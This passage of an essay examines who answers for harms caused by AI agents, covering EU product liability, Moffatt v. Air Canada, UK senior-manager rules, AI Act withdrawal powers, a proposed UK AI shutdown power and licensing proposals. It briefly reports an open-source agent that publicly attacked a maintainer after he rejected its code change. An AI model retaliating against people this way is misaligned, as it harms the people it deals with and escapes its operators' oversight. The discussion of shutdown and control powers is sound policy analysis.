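Under the theorem, the lender could also remove the impossibility by passing the reviewer's corrections through a second employee, who makes small changes before the agent receives them. The loop would then have three members, so the maximum total would rise from 80 to 120 per cent, but no applicant would be better off. Part of the total may also fall to the AI agent, which cannot be held accountable for it.

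Tibebu and Shemtaga report that the impossibility also disappears if responsibility requires only that the group as a whole caused the outcome. Courts and regulators already do something similar when they address a firm as a whole. The theorem is therefore a better argument against dividing all responsibility among individuals than against holding organisations to account.

### Interviews about accountability that no one can achieve

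Nguyen and colleagues make a similar claim without mathematics. They argue that some combinations of people, systems and institutions make accountability impossible however hard anyone tries, and call this "constitutive AI unaccountability". They base this claim on 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals (13 with a technical perspective, seven legal and seven "sociotechnical", such as researchers on responsible AI). The interviews came from a broader project on accountability, so they were not designed to test this idea.

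The team sorted the material into nine categories and 20 themes, including commercial secrecy, chains of suppliers and pressure for profit. Practitioners and scholars noticed different problems. Twenty passages from the interviews and none from the papers described practitioners who didn't know about or use the standards for their work. Firms that portray AI as inevitable or too complex to govern came up in 27 passages from the papers and four from the interviews. These counts measure how much material supports each theme, not how common the problems are.

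The detailed findings are milder than the phrase "however hard anyone tries" suggests. Nguyen and colleagues place the conditions on a scale. A firm can fix some of them with existing measures, such as assigning responsibilities clearly. Most would require new rules or incentives, which are possible but contested. Accountability is impossible in principle only at the far end of the scale, for example because an AI system cannot experience punishment. That does not excuse the lender. A computer science professor they interviewed remarked that you sue the owner if a dog bites you.

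Nguyen and colleagues turned their 20 themes into questions and asked them about OpenClaw, open-source software for running AI agents. One OpenClaw agent had proposed a change to matplotlib, a programming library. When a maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him. Nobody could identify the agent's operator for over a week.

The team found 17 of the 20 conditions in this case and acknowledged that choosing such an autonomous system may partly explain the result. At least two of the questions would also count against any current AI system: whether it has the characteristics of a natural person, and whether it can understand or experience consequences.

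The operator's anonymity was a serious obstacle to accountability, since a forum cannot question someone it cannot find. But the operator of a perfectly predictable agent could have stayed anonymous too. The lender cannot stay anonymous, because its name is on every refusal letter.

### Who answers for the refused carers

Nobody at the lender chose to refuse carers or could have predicted that the agent would. The manager may deserve blame for skipping retests, and the engineer for failing to warn her, but neither deserves as much blame as someone who deliberately refused 300 people because they looked after relatives. If both took reasonable care, perhaps no individual deserves blame.

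The lender still has to answer, because it chose to delegate these decisions instead of keeping them with its staff. The regulator can ask why the agent was able to change after the board approved it, who was supposed to notice, why the lender learned of the problem from a customer, and what it will do for the carers. The lender would owe answers even if no one had foreseen the refusals, and even if the manager and the engineer had both left. The law determines whether the lender must also pay, or whether a named manager faces a penalty.

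Surprise is also a weaker excuse the second time. Suppose six months later the agent begins to refuse people who have recently moved house. The lender may not have foreseen that either, but it now knows that the notes can cause this kind of fault. A manager who left them switched on without better tests can no longer say she had no warning.

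## How the law holds firms and managers answerable without control

Even if the manager deserves little blame for the first fault, the law may still hold someone answerable for it. A court can make a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product, however careful the manufacturer was. It can also treat what an AI agent wrote as the words of the firm that used it. A financial regulator can penalise a named senior manager who did too little to prevent a breach. Nobody has to explain how the system reached a particular decision, but other facts must still be proved, such as that the product was defective or that the manager did too little.

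### Liability for a defective product

Someone who sues for negligence must show that the other side was careless. Product liability removes that requirement. The EU has had such rules since 1985, and their replacement, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), applies to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. It entitles individuals to compensation for death, injury, damage to property, and the destruction of data that they do not use professionally.

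A refused loan is none of these, so a home-heating system is a better example. Suppose an AI agent controls a family's boiler and learns from their habits that it can save money by turning the heating off when nobody is home. The family goes away in January, a pipe freezes and bursts, and the repairs cost €9,000.

Under the directive, software is a product even if customers use it only over the internet. In the preamble, the European Parliament and Council (2024) name AI systems as an example and treat their developers as manufacturers. A firm that develops a product for its own use is also a manufacturer, so a business that builds an agent on somebody else's model may be liable for the agent. If the heating company bought its model from a developer and the model caused the defect, the family can claim the full €9,000 from either firm.

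Manufacturers can generally escape liability by proving that a defect probably arose after the sale, so the heating company might argue that its system was safe when it left the warehouse and developed the dangerous behaviour later. But this defence is not available when the defect comes from software within the "manufacturer's control", which lasts for as long as the manufacturer is able to supply updates. A manufacturer can therefore be in control in the legal sense without knowing what its product is doing, and so without effective control of it. According to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should also remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

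The company has one defence that resembles the excuses at the lender. It can try to prove that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Courts judge this by the most advanced knowledge accessible, not by what the company's own engineers knew. A trial in an empty house in freezing weather would probably have revealed the fault, so this defence should fail here. It might succeed for behaviour that no known test could have found. Member states may restrict or exclude the defence.

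### What the injured person must prove

The family has to prove that the system was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The plumber's invoice proves the damage. The other two points could be much harder to prove if they depended on how a neural network works, but the directive helps claimants in several ways.

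The family first needs enough evidence to make the claim plausible, such as a record in the heating app that the boiler was off for three days of frost. The court must then order the company to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate. This can include documents the company has to compile specially, and the court can require it to present them in an understandable form. The court presumes that the system was defective if the company doesn't comply, or if the family shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, for instance by keeping no log where the law requires one.

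Suppose the company hands over everything and the experts still can't say why the agent turned the boiler off. The court must then presume a defect, a causal link or both if the family faces excessive difficulties in proving the point, in particular because of technical complexity, and shows that it is likely. The family doesn't have to explain how the AI works or how its workings make the case hard to prove. The company can rebut the presumption, perhaps by showing that the pipe had already corroded through. The manufacturer therefore bears much of the risk that nobody can explain the system.

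### How far the directive has become national law

Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late that summer, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken initial steps, and the firm knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany published its act on 27 October, as A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports. On 4 December, *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), by the law firm Matheson, reported that Ireland had still not published a draft, although the responsible department had indicated that it would meet the deadline.

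These delays matter because people generally can't rely on a directive itself when they sue a private company. In a country that is late, the family would have to sue under the old national law, which judges would interpret in line with the directive as far as they could.

The national laws will also differ somewhat. Finland will continue to exclude the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, while Germany will keep it for most products. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) reports that Finland and Sweden propose to drop the word "excessive" from the test of how severe a claimant's difficulties must be. Reed Smith doubts whether the directive permits this. German courts will be able to order disclosure from third parties such as software suppliers, as well as from the defendant, which would help a family whose heating company never had access to the model.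 But a third party can refuse to reveal its own trade secrets, and its refusal does not create a presumption that the product was defective.

Great Britain still applies a 1987 act based on the old EU rules, although Northern Ireland must adopt the new ones. In its consultation *Product liability*, the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, provisionally proposes to include software and AI systems in the definition of a product. It opened the consultation on 8 October 2026 and expects to report in late 2027, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026). The government will then decide whether to legislate.

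### The agent's words as the firm's own

A firm that uses an AI system can also be liable because the law treats the system's output as the firm's own conduct. The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. He asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, the reduced prices the airline offered after a death in the family. The chatbot told him he could travel first and apply for the reduction within 90 days of the date his ticket was issued. Its answer linked to a page on the same website where the airline stated that it did not give these reductions after travel. Moffatt bought his tickets, flew and applied in time, but Air Canada refused to pay.

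The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the claim remarkable. It found that the chatbot was part of the website, so the airline was responsible for what it told customers, and that Moffatt did not have to check one part of the website against another. The tribunal awarded him C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

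To win his claim for negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that the chatbot's statement was misleading, that the airline had not taken reasonable care over its accuracy, and that he had reasonably relied on it and lost money. He had a screenshot of the conversation, and nobody needed to find out how the chatbot had produced the answer. Other courts don't have to follow a small-claims tribunal, but the reasoning would apply easily to the lender. If its agent offers an applicant a loan at 6 per cent and she signs a lease because of it, the lender can't avoid the consequences by saying that no employee wrote the letter.

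English law probably leads to a similar result, though not by treating the AI as an employee. Under vicarious liability, an employer answers for wrongs that its staff commit at work. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, has drafted one on AI. HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement* reports the draft's conclusion that vicarious liability doesn't extend to AI systems, because they have no legal personality and so are not other people whose wrongs the firm could answer for. But an employer can be liable if an employee uses AI negligently. SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms* reports that the draft also considers false statements by chatbots under the existing law of negligent misstatement and defamation.

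In the United States, Derek Mobley is trying to extend liability to a software supplier, Workday. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used its screening software, and that the software discriminated against him by race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal court in California let him argue that Workday had acted as the employers' legal agent because they had handed it part of the job of rejecting candidates. In May 2025 the court allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. These rulings were preliminary and did not find that Workday had discriminated, but they suggest that a supplier whose software does an employer's work may be liable alongside the employer.

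An AI system's conduct is harder to attribute to a firm when the law requires intent. A court can hold a lender to a letter that nobody there intended to send, but many crimes, including most forms of hacking, depend on what a person knew or meant to do. *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026) calls criminal intent a hurdle to establishing criminal responsibility under Maltese law for what an AI system does. If a firm's AI agents break into another company's computers and no employee wanted or expected it, the victim may have a good claim for damages while a prosecutor has no one to charge.

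### The named manager

The British rules for senior managers in finance hold individuals responsible. Each senior manager needs the regulator's approval and has a written statement of the parts of the business she is responsible for. The lender must therefore decide who is in charge of its agent before anything goes wrong, and it would struggle to get approval for somebody too junior for the job.

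The regulator can fine a senior manager or ban her from such work when her firm breaks a rule. It must first prove that the firm committed the breach, that she was responsible for the activity concerned, and that she did not take the steps a person in her position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent it. In 2013 Parliament passed a law that would have made senior managers in banks prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but in 2016 it replaced this with the present rule.

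Regulators have already applied the idea of reasonable steps to technology that a supplier ran. In 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers' accounts to a new computer platform operated by a company in the same group. The move left many customers unable to use their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 under a conduct rule for senior managers. The regulator did not expect him to operate the platform himself, but it found failings in how he supervised the supplier, because he had not ensured that the bank obtained enough assurance of the supplier's readiness.

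The manager at the lender is in a similar position in relation to the developer of its model. She can't explain a score of 0.20, and the regulator doesn't have to ask her to. It can ask whether she ordered tests after the engineer added the notes, what she did when the refusal rate changed, and whether staff could stop the agent at a weekend. The regulator would have a good case against her if she had skipped retests to save money, but probably none if she had ordered them often and acted on the results.

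Although Mills has doubts about human control over AI that acts alone, he would keep both firms and individuals accountable under the existing rules. He asks the FCA for clearer guidance on what counts as reasonable steps. The FCA has promised a guide to good and poor practice. Managers would benefit most from examples involving agents that act alone, such as how often to retest one that keeps notes and how soon somebody must be able to stop it. Without such examples, a cautious manager may collect paperwork that protects her but does little for customers.

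The burden of proof makes records important. In a product claim, a manufacturer that withholds evidence faces a presumption that its product was defective. When a regulator pursues a manager, gaps in the evidence may instead weaken the regulator's case. Parliament could return to the 2013 approach, but then a careful manager who could not prove her care would lose. It seems fairer to leave the burden with the regulator and require the lender to record its tests, changes and interventions from the start.

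### Whether liability without control is fair

Matthias thought it unjust to hold people responsible for what a learning machine does when nobody has enough control over it. The heating company could make the same complaint. It tested its product, broke no safety rule, and still has to pay €9,000 because the software learned something in a customer's house.

The usual reply is that the company chose to sell, and profits from, a product that learns, while the family chose neither the design nor the risk. If one home in 10,000 floods this way each year, the company can expect to cover each €9,000 loss by charging every customer 90 cents a year. Without liability, a few families bear the entire loss. The European Parliament and Council defend liability without fault on this ground, calling it the only adequate way to share the risks of modern production fairly. The company is also better placed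 than the family to reduce those risks, and it has a financial reason to do so if it pays for the damage. Ordering the company to pay for a burst pipe does not mean blaming anybody who works there.

The reply is weaker for a small supplier that earns little from a product and can't influence how its customers use it. The directive partly addresses this by exempting a component maker from liability if it proves that the defect came from the finished product's design or that product's manufacturer's instructions. Liability can also make useful products more expensive. At a hearing reported in the Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026), Julian Kulaga of the German Chamber of Industry and Commerce warned that the German draft could do this, partly because it lacked safeguards for trade secrets. Lawmakers later added an expert procedure to protect such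 secrets.

The argument from profit doesn't justify punishing managers without fault. A manager is paid a salary, and she may have inherited an agent that her predecessor approved. The regulator must prove that she failed to take reasonable steps, which is an important protection against scapegoating her. It protects her fully only if the regulator considers what she had the power to do. Suppose she asked twice for money to retest the agent and the board refused both times. A finding against her alone would repeat the mistake of blaming the person nearest the machine, and the regulator should turn to the firm and the directors who refused.

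### Losses that these rules miss

The right to compensation is worth little if the firm can't pay. Software makes the problem worse because one faulty update can reach every customer at once. Suppose the heating company has assets of €3 million and 2,000 homes flood on a single cold night. The claims total €18 million, so each family could recover at most €1,500 of its €9,000 from the company. The families could also sue the developer of the model if the model was defective, and the importer if the company is outside the EU. The directive allows but does not require member states to set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent firms, preferably without public money. At the German hearing, the federation of consumer organisations called for a fund, modelled on the country's insolvency fund for package holidays, if such cases show a need for one. When the Bundestag passed the new act,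 it made a non-binding request that the government examine a privately financed fund and compulsory insurance for the EU representatives of foreign manufacturers.

Free software can leave a victim with no manufacturer to sue, because the directive excludes open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a hobbyist publishes a free AI agent and it deletes a user's family photographs, the user has no claim under the directive. She would have one if a company had built the same agent into a product and sold it to her.

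Small losses spread over many people are a different problem. Suppose the lender's agent wrongly adds a £6 fee to 50,000 loans. The lender gains £300,000, and no borrower will go to court over £6. Some legal systems let one body sue on behalf of everyone affected. In Ireland, approved organisations have been able to bring such actions for consumers since 2024, but the general ban on outside funding of lawsuits makes them hard to pay for, according to Mondaq's *Navigating the Evolving Product Liability Landscape*. The Law Commission of England and Wales has begun to study whether to introduce class actions for consumers, according to the law firm Wiggin. Until such actions are practical, borrowers depend mainly on a regulator to notice the fee and make the lender repay it, since they get nothing if the regulator only fines the manager.

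The Product Liability Directive does not cover the refused carers, because purely financial loss and discrimination are not by themselves grounds for a claim under it. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault in claims for damage caused by AI, including purely financial loss and discrimination. Micallef Grimaud reports that the Commission formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025.

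Some of the carers may have other claims. If a British lender treats an applicant worse because her relative is disabled, that can be unlawful discrimination against her. Once she proves facts from which a court could infer discrimination in the absence of another explanation, the lender loses unless it proves that it did not discriminate, which will be difficult if it can't explain its agent. Under the GDPR, an applicant who proves that a breach of data protection law caused her damage is entitled to compensation unless the organisation shows that it was in no way responsible. A carer whose relative is elderly but not disabled, and whose data the lender handled lawfully, may have no claim for damages. She would depend on the regulator to stop the agent from refusing other carers.

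## What it means to withdraw an AI system's permission to operate

The agent itself has no permission to withdraw, so to stop it from refusing carers, an authority has to act on a permission that a firm holds, which could be one of several. The lender holds a licence, which in Britain comes from the FCA. Some products need their own authorisation, as self-driving vehicles do in Great Britain under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. In the EU, most AI systems need no prior approval from an authority, but the AI Act lets authorities end a system's access to the market. US export controls can also restrict an American developer from supplying its model to foreigners.

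| | Firm's licence | Product's authorisation | Market access, AI system | Market access, general-purpose model | Right to supply certain users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | UK Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 | UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | EU AI Act, Articles 79–82 | EU AI Act, Article 93 | US export controls |
| Authority | FCA | Secretary of State | National market surveillance authority | European Commission | Department of Commerce |
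| Trigger | Firm fails the conditions for holding a licence, or consumers need protection | Unmet requirement, traffic infraction, or a minister's adverse conclusion | Risk to health, safety or fundamental rights | Commission finds it "necessary and appropriate" | National security or foreign policy |
| Evidence | The firm's conduct and resources | Facts about the vehicle or the responsible firm | Evaluation of the system | Documents, or an evaluation of the model | No public finding |
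| What must stop | Some or all lending | Self-driving under the authorisation | Sale or use of the system | Supply or use of the model | Supply to the users named |
| Appeal | Upper Tribunal | Tribunal | National courts | EU courts | Mostly within the department |
| Way back | FCA lifts the restriction, or grants a new licence | Minister lifts the suspension, or grants a new authorisation | Firm corrects the fault | Developer corrects the fault or makes binding commitments | Export licence, or the government lifts the order |
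| Start | April 2014 for consumer credit | Not yet usable | 2 August 2026, but most high-risk rules start later | 2 August 2026 | Current statute dates from 2018 |

### The lender's licence

The FCA can restrict or cancel a lender's permission if the firm fails, or is likely to fail, to meet the conditions for holding it. One condition is that the FCA must be able to supervise the firm effectively, given the complexity of its products and how it organises its business. Another is that the firm has adequate resources, including skilled staff. A lender that can't identify which version of its agent refused the carers may not meet either condition, and the FCA can conclude this without knowing why the agent refused them.

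Cancelling the permission would end the agent's 12,000 decisions a day, but it would also stop human officers from making new loans. Existing borrowers would still owe money, and somebody would need permission to collect it. The FCA can instead impose a narrower requirement, for example that the lender stop using the agent for refusals until it has tested how the agent treats carers. In urgent cases, such a requirement can take effect immediately.

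The lender can challenge either decision in the Upper Tribunal, a court independent of the FCA. To cancel a permission against the firm's wishes, the FCA must first warn the firm and consider its reply. A firm under a restriction can ask the FCA to lift it, while a firm that has lost its permission has to apply for a new one.

### Access to the European market

The AI Act lets authorities act against an AI system without restricting the rest of the firm's business. If a national authority has sufficient reason to think that a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must evaluate the system. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority orders the firm to correct, withdraw or recall it, normally within 15 working days. If the firm does too little, the authority can ban or restrict the system in its own country. Other member states and the Commission generally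 have three months to object. If none of them objects, every member state must take similar measures. Otherwise, the Commission decides whether the ban or restriction was justified.

In the Act, "withdrawal" means only preventing a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. A recall gets the system back from its users, takes it out of service or disables it. If the lender had bought the whole agent from a software company, a withdrawal would stop the company from selling it to other lenders, but this lender could go on using it to refuse carers until the authority ordered a recall.

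Under Article 80, an authority can also act against a developer who has wrongly classified a system as not high-risk. Article 82 covers a high-risk system that meets all the rules but still presents a risk. The Article 82 power may be the most useful one against a system that behaves in ways nobody expected, because the authority doesn't have to show that the firm did anything wrong.

These powers have applied since 2 August 2026, but an authority could do little with them against a credit-scoring agent yet, because the lender has few duties under the Act to break until the detailed rules for such systems start in December 2027. An article on Mondaq also finds it unclear how an authority would enforce an order if the AI ran outside the EU and caused harm inside it. That would matter less here, since the authority could address its order to a lender with offices and customers in the EU.

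Under Article 93, the Commission can ask the developer of a general-purpose model, such as the one the lender's agent runs on, to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can ask the developer to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm across the EU. The article does not repeat that condition for a recall, which only has to be necessary and appropriate. However, EU law also requires a recall to be proportionate, so the Commission would presumably need strong evidence.

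Before making a request, the Commission may hold talks with the developer and accept binding commitments instead. A developer that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A recall would take the model away from the lender and every other business in the EU that had built a product on it, including those whose products had harmed no one.

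### The right to supply foreign users

A lender can lose access to the model because of export controls, even if it has done nothing wrong. The US government uses these controls to keep sensitive goods and technology from particular countries, firms or people, and supplying technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export. In 2026 the government imposed an export control order on Anthropic, which then disabled Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

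The developer has fewer ways to contest such an order than a British lender has to contest an FCA decision. The Department of Commerce does not have to publish evidence, and the statute excludes most of the ordinary grounds on which American courts review agency decisions. The lender is in an even weaker position because the order isn't addressed to it. Its contract probably won't help either. Under Anthropic's standard terms, as quoted by Mondaq, the company may suspend a service that the law prohibits and owes customers nothing for their losses.

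Britain's own export controls, under the Export Control Act 2002, could cover AI. They mainly prevent technology from leaving the country, so they would not directly stop a British lender from using a British model on British applicants.

### The Automated Vehicles Act

British law on self-driving vehicles is the most complete statutory example of a permission attached to an AI product. It specifies in advance who is responsible for the system and what happens if the system proves unfit.

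A minister can authorise a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally. *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a guide by the law firm CMS, explains that driving legally means having an "acceptably low risk" of committing a traffic infraction. The minister can attach conditions, such as allowing the vehicle to drive itself only on motorways in daylight.

Each authorisation names a firm, the authorised self-driving entity, which would typically be the manufacturer or the software developer. The firm must ensure the vehicle keeps meeting the requirements after the sale. If a software update makes the car worse at spotting cyclists, the firm is accountable, however many suppliers contributed to the update.

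The person in the driving seat has a much smaller role. Section 46, reproduced in SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*, defines her as the "user-in-charge" if she is in the vehicle and in a position to control it, but is not controlling it because the self-driving feature is on. She generally commits no offence through the way the car drives, for example if it runs a red light, but she must still have insurance and take over when the car properly prompts her to. For vehicles that need nobody in that seat, the Act provides for a licensed operator to oversee the journey.

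This arrangement makes it harder to use the person nearest the machine as a moral crumple zone. A firm also can't obtain authorisation for a car that is safe only because somebody is watching the road. By definition, a vehicle drives itself only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. The operator in Uber's test car was there to do that monitoring, so the immunity would not have protected her.

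If something goes wrong, the minister can vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Varying it might mean limiting the car to roads where it drives well. A suspension may last for a fixed period or indefinitely, and the minister can lift it at any time. Under the ordinary procedure in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the minister must first send the firm a notice with reasons and consider its response.

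The firm can then appeal to a tribunal on grounds that correspond to the triggers. If the minister relied on a traffic infraction, the firm can argue that no infraction took place. It can also argue that it met the requirements, that the minister's conclusion rested on a mistaken fact, that the decision was unreasonable, or that the minister did not follow the procedure. If any ground succeeds, the tribunal must allow the appeal and can have the decision undone.

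No one has to explain the car's neural network to answer any of these questions. A video of the junction may be enough to show that the car ran the red light. The Act also provides other powers, including fines, and makes it a crime for the responsible firm to withhold safety information or give false information. Inspectors can investigate an accident to find its causes without deciding who was to blame.

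Most of this is not yet in operation. The minister can't authorise any vehicle until a statement of safety principles has taken effect, so there is no authorisation to withdraw yet. The government has aimed to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027. A separate permit system for automated taxi and bus services came into force on 15 May 2026, without its section on civil sanctions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*.

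An equivalent law for lending would name one firm that answers for the agent, limit the loans the agent may decide, and protect the reviewer who had ten seconds for each case. The trigger would be harder to define, because everyone can agree that a light is red, but people can disagree about whether a lender should count the time an applicant spends caring for a relative.

### The proposed British power to shut down AI

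Neither the FCA nor a transport minister could do much about an AI system attacking hospital computers. In 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour and Co-operative MP, proposed a power for such emergencies in UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. He worked on it with the campaign group ControlAI, according to the group's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. Eleven other MPs added their names: seven Labour, two Conservative, one Plaid Cymru and one independent.

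The amendment would have allowed regulations to give the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to shut down a data centre or an AI system running in one. The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- Somebody or something had compromised important computer systems or disrupted their operation.
- An AI system running in a data centre had caused or contributed to this, whether or not it acted autonomously.
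- The result was a "catastrophic risk", such as large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

Data centres would have had to install the equipment needed to obey such an order and practise using it. After a shutdown, they could not have reopened until they had reported the incident and taken steps to prevent another. The minister would have had to report to Parliament within seven days. To enforce these duties, officials could also have closed premises or turned systems off themselves. The operator could then have gone to the High Court, which could have cancelled the measures or awarded compensation.

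Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that Andrea Miotti, the head of ControlAI, claimed the power would also help if someone were developing superintelligent AI on British soil. This is doubtful, because the wording covered AI systems that a data centre had made available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to providers of essential services. A model that its developer was still testing in private would probably have fallen outside the definition, however dangerous it was. The minister also could not have used the power until some system had been compromised.

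On 16 June the Commons debated the bill and rejected, by 255 votes to 77, a clause that would have required a strategy on Britain's reliance on foreign technology, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The shutdown power was also left out of the bill. In September Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, tried to add a similar power in the House of Lords, arguing that the government had no clear statutory power to order an emergency shutdown.

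The UK government rejected a call for an AI "kill switch" on 11 September. Its spokesperson said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in the UK would not prevent people from developing or misusing them elsewhere (LBC, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'*, 2026). This is a good objection to relying on a kill switch against foreign models, but a weaker objection to having one at all, since an attack might come from a data centre in Britain.

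Ministers continued to pursue the subject. A week earlier, Howse (2026) had reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that they were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security. On 19 October the government tabled its own AI amendment to help it learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026) objected in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the new clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world and to penalise those that did not cooperate.

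When MPs debated the bill again in late November, they discussed gathering information rather than shutting systems down. Jack Miller, whose firm HelmGuard monitors its own AI agents, writes in *Cyber security* that a clause in the bill lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Miller objects that a firm can't lose oversight it never had. When the MP Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, he replied that he might have to write to her. The bill was still not law in early December, when ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* described it as upcoming.

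### Proposals to license advanced AI

All these powers either work on permissions that exist for other reasons or take effect once a system is already in use. Some researchers have proposed a licence for the AI itself. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung and colleagues, 2023) covers the most capable models, which may have dangerous abilities that even their developers don't expect, and which spread easily once released. It recommends safety standards, a duty to register and report to the government, and a regulator with power to enforce the standards. As one option, developers would need a licence to release such a model widely, or even to train it, which the paper compares to aviation, drug manufacturing and banking.

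In *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2024), Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale propose licensing AI by use, so their proposal would apply to the lender. They think regulators have relied too much on remedies that come after the harm. Before using high-risk AI, a firm would have to prove that the system is secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate for its purpose and correctable. Under such a rule, the lender would have had to satisfy an official about the agent's notes before the first carer applied, and any doubt would have counted against the lender.

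A common objection is that licences protect large firms. If an application costs $10 million, that is 0.05 per cent of sales for a company with sales of $20 billion, and half of sales for a start-up with sales of $20 million. Jeremy Howard (2023) argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that requiring licences for AI models would concentrate power in the few organisations allowed to use the best ones. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged this danger, but their licensing proposal would spare most start-ups because it covers only the most capable models, which few start-ups can afford to train. Malgieri and Pasquale's version would be harder on small firms, since a small lender and a large bank might both need a licence for the same kind of agent.

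Critics also doubt that officials could judge the applications. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, pointed out that a licensing agency would need technical staff, who are scarce, and an agreed standard of safety, which researchers had not produced. A licence from an agency that can't judge the system might do harm by reassuring the public.

Licensing was more popular in 2023 than it has been since. In May of that year, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, urged the US Senate to create an agency that could grant and revoke licences for the most capable AI. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley published a similar framework in September, but Congress did not enact it. In 2025, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. California's 2025 law on advanced models requires large developers to publish their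 safety plans and report serious incidents, but does not require them to have a licence. The EU requires high-risk systems to be assessed before they go on sale, but for most uses, including credit scoring, developers assess their own systems. China has come closer to licensing by requiring many public chatbots to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before launch.

The objection that governments lack the expertise to license AI is somewhat weaker now. Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading models, and the prime minister, Andy Burnham, has offered its help to other countries. The institute can't refuse anyone permission to operate, but its work shows that a government can hire people who understand these systems. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactics, suggested to ITPro that Britain consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country,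 which would be a simple form of licence.

The burden of licensing remains a concern. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK and 11 per cent in the EU, compared with the United States, and she blames regulation. But Britain had no licence for AI models, so these figures can't show how much of a burden a licence would be.

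### The case that withdrawal is enough

If nobody can explain an AI system and its owner can't reliably control it, an authority could simply take away the permission to use it. The case for relying on that power alone has four premises:

1. An authority can withdraw permission without an explanation of the system.
2. Withdrawal stops the harm.
3. The threat of withdrawal makes firms careful.
4. Accountability requires nothing else.

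To withdraw an AI system's permission to operate, an authority needs to know only what the system did. A minister can suspend a self-driving car's authorisation if it runs red lights, and the FCA can restrict a lender whose AI agent turns away creditworthy applicants, even while engineers still disagree about the cause. Similarly, a regulator can take a drug off the market if it is killing patients, before anyone knows how it does so. Withdrawal therefore avoids the difficulties with attributions, counterfactuals and the model's explanations of its own behaviour.

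Withdrawal also stops faults that nobody has found, which a correction cannot fix. If the lender deletes the agent's notes about carers, the agent may still refuse people who have recently moved house. Switching the agent off prevents all of its 120 errors a day, whereas compensation usually arrives long after the applicant has lost the house.

A firm can't easily treat the threat of withdrawal as a cost of doing business. Suppose the agent earns the lender £40 million a year and proper retests cost £2 million a year. If skipping the tests carries a one-in-four chance of a £3 million fine, the expected cost is £750,000, so the lender saves money by skipping them. If the lender instead faces a one-in-four chance of losing the agent for a year, the expected cost is £10 million, and running the tests saves money. The regulator doesn't have to specify the tests or understand the model better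 than the lender does. The lender knows its own business and has £40 million a year at stake, so it will look for faults itself, press the developer for better information and keep enough loan officers to manage without the agent.

Bovens's definition gives considerable support to the fourth premise, even though that premise sounds the least plausible, because a fair procedure for withdrawal includes every part of the relation he describes. The authority gives notice and reasons, the firm defends its decision to use the system, the authority judges the defence, and the firm may lose its permission. A tribunal can then check whether the authority got it right.

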